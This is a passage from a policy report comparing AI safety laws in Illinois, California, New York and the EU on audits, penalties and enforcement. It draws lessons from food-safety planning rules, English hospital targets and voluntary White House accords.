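*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois's annual audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. California considered requiring an audit but left it out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification.

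Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and suggest improvements. They must also assess its internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated senior staff to implement the rules and given those staff enough power. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

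Of the requirements in the three state laws, the audit comes closest to checking how a company manages its targets. An auditor could ask whether the risk owner for hacking is able to stop the coding agent's release, and what happened the last time she tried. But the audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so a company that had promised to stop only 90% of attacks could pass by doing that.

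The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before an experiment that made their auditors more honest. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to please the client, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators then have to check the auditors as well as the companies.

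### The EU's law and code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties, which began in August 2025, don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

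The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail of the EU AI Act's duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets those duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter asks for much of what earlier sections have described:

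- For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers in measurable terms, usually based on capabilities, with at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must justify its criteria for accepting a risk and include a safety margin.
- It goes ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable under those criteria.
- It assigns responsibility for overseeing risk, for owning each risk, for supporting and monitoring the work, and for independent assurance.
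- It gives the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The third item resembles the three lines model, with the board at the top. The fourth covers resources, a gap that Ziosi and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks. The code also counts the theft of model weights as an incident to be reported within five days, even if no one is injured.

The company still chooses the criteria, but it has to defend them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. After reading several companies' criteria, the office can ask the company with the loosest ones why they are so much looser than the rest. The American state laws give officials no comparable power to demand stricter criteria before a release.

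### Penalties and enforcement

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the American laws cover in full. New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's bill also originally allowed a $10 million fine. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which would usually cost the developer far more than an American fine.

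Neither California's Attorney General nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty under these rules. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and the main duties in New York and Illinois haven't taken effect.

The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how hard the law may be to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required protections against misaligned behaviour, which the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A prosecutor would first have to prove what the framework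 required, and then that OpenAI had failed to do it.

### How planning rules worked in food safety

Other industries have the longest record with this kind of law. American meat and fish plants have had to follow a system called HACCP since the late 1990s. Each plant finds the points in its process where it can control a hazard, such as the cooking stage. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, monitors whether the limit is met, and corrects any breach. In this report's terms, the law requires every plant to have indicators, thresholds and responses, but lets the plant choose them.

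Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and that illnesses from seven kinds of food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures have no comparison group, so other changes may explain some of the declines.

Compliance was much worse. Officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including 42 that hadn't fully analysed their hazards. Government inspectors were in these plants all the time and could see whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Two large offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Inspectors visited fish plants once a year, and about half the time the product line they had come to inspect wasn't running.

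A state official reviewing an AI developer's framework will have the same difficulty. She can check that it has a threshold for hacking, but to judge whether the threshold is too high, she needs to know about as much as the people who set it. New York has at least planned for the cost by charging large developers for the office that will supervise them.

### Voluntary accords

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These terms are close to what Illinois will require, but the accord has no legal penalty, and a company that drops its auditor breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

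Companies' record on an earlier set of White House commitments suggests what to expect. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight commitments, including to test their models and secure the weights, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring system based on these commitments to grade each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

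The study measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero. But outsiders get little assurance from a promise they can't check. Later pledges had gaps too. Sixteen companies promised at a Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them, but METR counted only twelve published policies in 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, which is probably its clearest improvement on the pledges.

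### Internal targets and mandates compared

| | Internal target | External mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Leadership, sometimes after negotiating with teams | Lawmakers or a regulator; under the AI laws, they set the duty and the company fills in the content |
| Who can change it | Leadership, at any time | Only lawmakers or the regulator, though the company can rewrite its own framework |
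| What evidence counts | Whatever the company decides, including confidential test results | Published documents, reports to the state and, in Illinois, an auditor's findings |
| Who checks | Managers, a risk team or internal audit | Public officials, independent auditors and, indirectly, whistleblowers |
| What a miss costs | A lost bonus, a delayed release, embarrassment or nothing | A fine; in the EU, possibly the right to sell the model |
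| How fast it adapts | Days or weeks | Usually years |

The main advantage of internal targets is that they can be changed quickly, as the last row shows. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. Technical standards change even more slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that most AI standards predate today's general-purpose models. If a law passed in 2025 had set the share of attacks that developers must stop, that figure would have been out of date before the law took effect. OpenAI, by contrast, changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident.

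A company can also weaken an internal target in a day. Anthropic, for example, did not need anyone's permission to drop its implied pledge to pause.

### What sanctions did to English hospitals

English hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a government sets targets and punishes managers for missing them. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each hospital, based largely on waiting times. In the first year, 12 hospitals received no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. The maximum wait for planned treatment fell in steps from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland also wanted shorter waits but didn't rate its hospitals or threaten their managers as England did.

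Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) found that long hospital waits fell in England relative to Scotland. Because both countries had public hospitals and growing budgets, England's sanctions are the most likely explanation. In a 2010 study, they looked for signs that hospitals had neglected unmeasured work or sent patients home less healthy, and found none.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) also reported large improvements. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood collected many examples of gaming. Some patients waited in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when they entered the building. Around a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met the target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments,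 which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight.

These findings are compatible because Propper and colleagues measured averages across many hospitals, and a national average can improve while a smaller group of patients suffers serious harm. The second result is more worrying for AI than for hospitals, since one serious AI failure could outweigh many small improvements.

Officials in the hospital regime could also measure a common result, the number of months a patient had waited, and the AI laws have no equivalent. An AI regulator could impose similar sanctions for simple coverage measures, such as the share of requests that pass through a misuse filter. But if it punished managers for the number of dangerous incidents they reported, it would probably get fewer reports.

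### Do mandates protect careful companies?

A company that spends six months strengthening its safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires both to do the work, neither gains by skipping it. Anthropic no longer promises to pause because, it said, less careful developers would carry on without it, which is in effect an argument for a rule that covers everyone.

The American state laws give careful companies only a little of this protection. They require every developer they cover to have a framework, so a competitor can't save money by having none. But each company must comply with its own framework, and a strict one creates more ways to break the law than a loose one. Suppose one developer promises to stop 99.5% of attacks and stops 99%, while a rival promises "reasonable safeguards" and stops 90%. The first developer has broken its promise and may have to pay a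 fine, even though its product is much safer.

Careful companies would benefit from a common minimum. The EU's code moves toward one because a single office sees every company's criteria. A legislature could also fix a few minimum protections that change slowly, such as two-person approval for access to weights, and leave the rest to the companies. But no state can protect its developers from a foreign competitor that doesn't operate there. All three American laws also exempt developers with lower revenue from most duties, although California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous too.

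### Do enforceable targets become vaguer?

If a company can be fined for missing a published target, its lawyers will want a target that is easy to meet. Coglianese and Lazer explain the incentive with a simple model, in which a company studies a problem voluntarily if the expected benefit of acting on the results exceeds the cost of the study. A rule that forces the company to act on whatever it finds lowers that expected benefit, so the company may choose not to do the study.

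Suppose a developer is considering a $200,000 study of weaknesses in its filters. The study has a 50% chance of finding an improvement worth $600,000 to the company. Otherwise, it will find a flaw that would cost the company $1 million to fix, mostly to benefit people outside the company.

| | The company may ignore the results | The company must act on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of acting | 50% × $600,000 = $300,000 | $300,000 − 50% × $1,000,000 = −$200,000 |
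| After paying for the study | $100,000 | −$400,000 |

Without a rule, the company does the study, makes the cheap improvement and ignores the expensive flaw. If a rule applies only to studies it chooses to do, the company skips the study, and the public loses the cheap improvement too. To get the study done, the state would also have to require it, with an expected penalty of more than $400,000 for skipping it. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, the company must face a more than 40% chance of paying the full amount.

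The timing of two companies' decisions fits this argument. xAI dropped the two numerical limits from its framework in June 2026, six months after SB 53 began to apply. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Neither case shows that the law was the reason, since both companies had other motives for wanting more freedom, and many frameworks were vague before any law applied to them.

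Lawmakers can also regulate how companies word their frameworks. New York requires detail and the EU's code calls for measurable tiers, so a company that uses vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift" may not comply. This works only if officials are willing to reject a vague framework, and neither rule has yet been tested on that point.

Regulators could also punish dishonesty about a target instead of failure to reach it. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Use of the chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, but pollution also fell in neighbouring states without such a law, so the planning rule may explain only part of the drop.

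California already has part of such a rule for AI. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This would probably prohibit a company from knowingly describing a missed safety goal as met, even if the goal wasn't part of its framework. A complete rule would also require developers to publish specific goals and results. The hypothetical developer would then have to disclose that it aimed to stop 99.67% of attacks but stopped 99.2%, and could be fined for hiding the result but not for missing the goal.

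That would encourage ambitious targets where the company benefits from meeting them. It would do much less for protections that cost the company a lot and mainly benefit others, since a company could miss the same target every year and just publish the result. The state has to require those protections directly.
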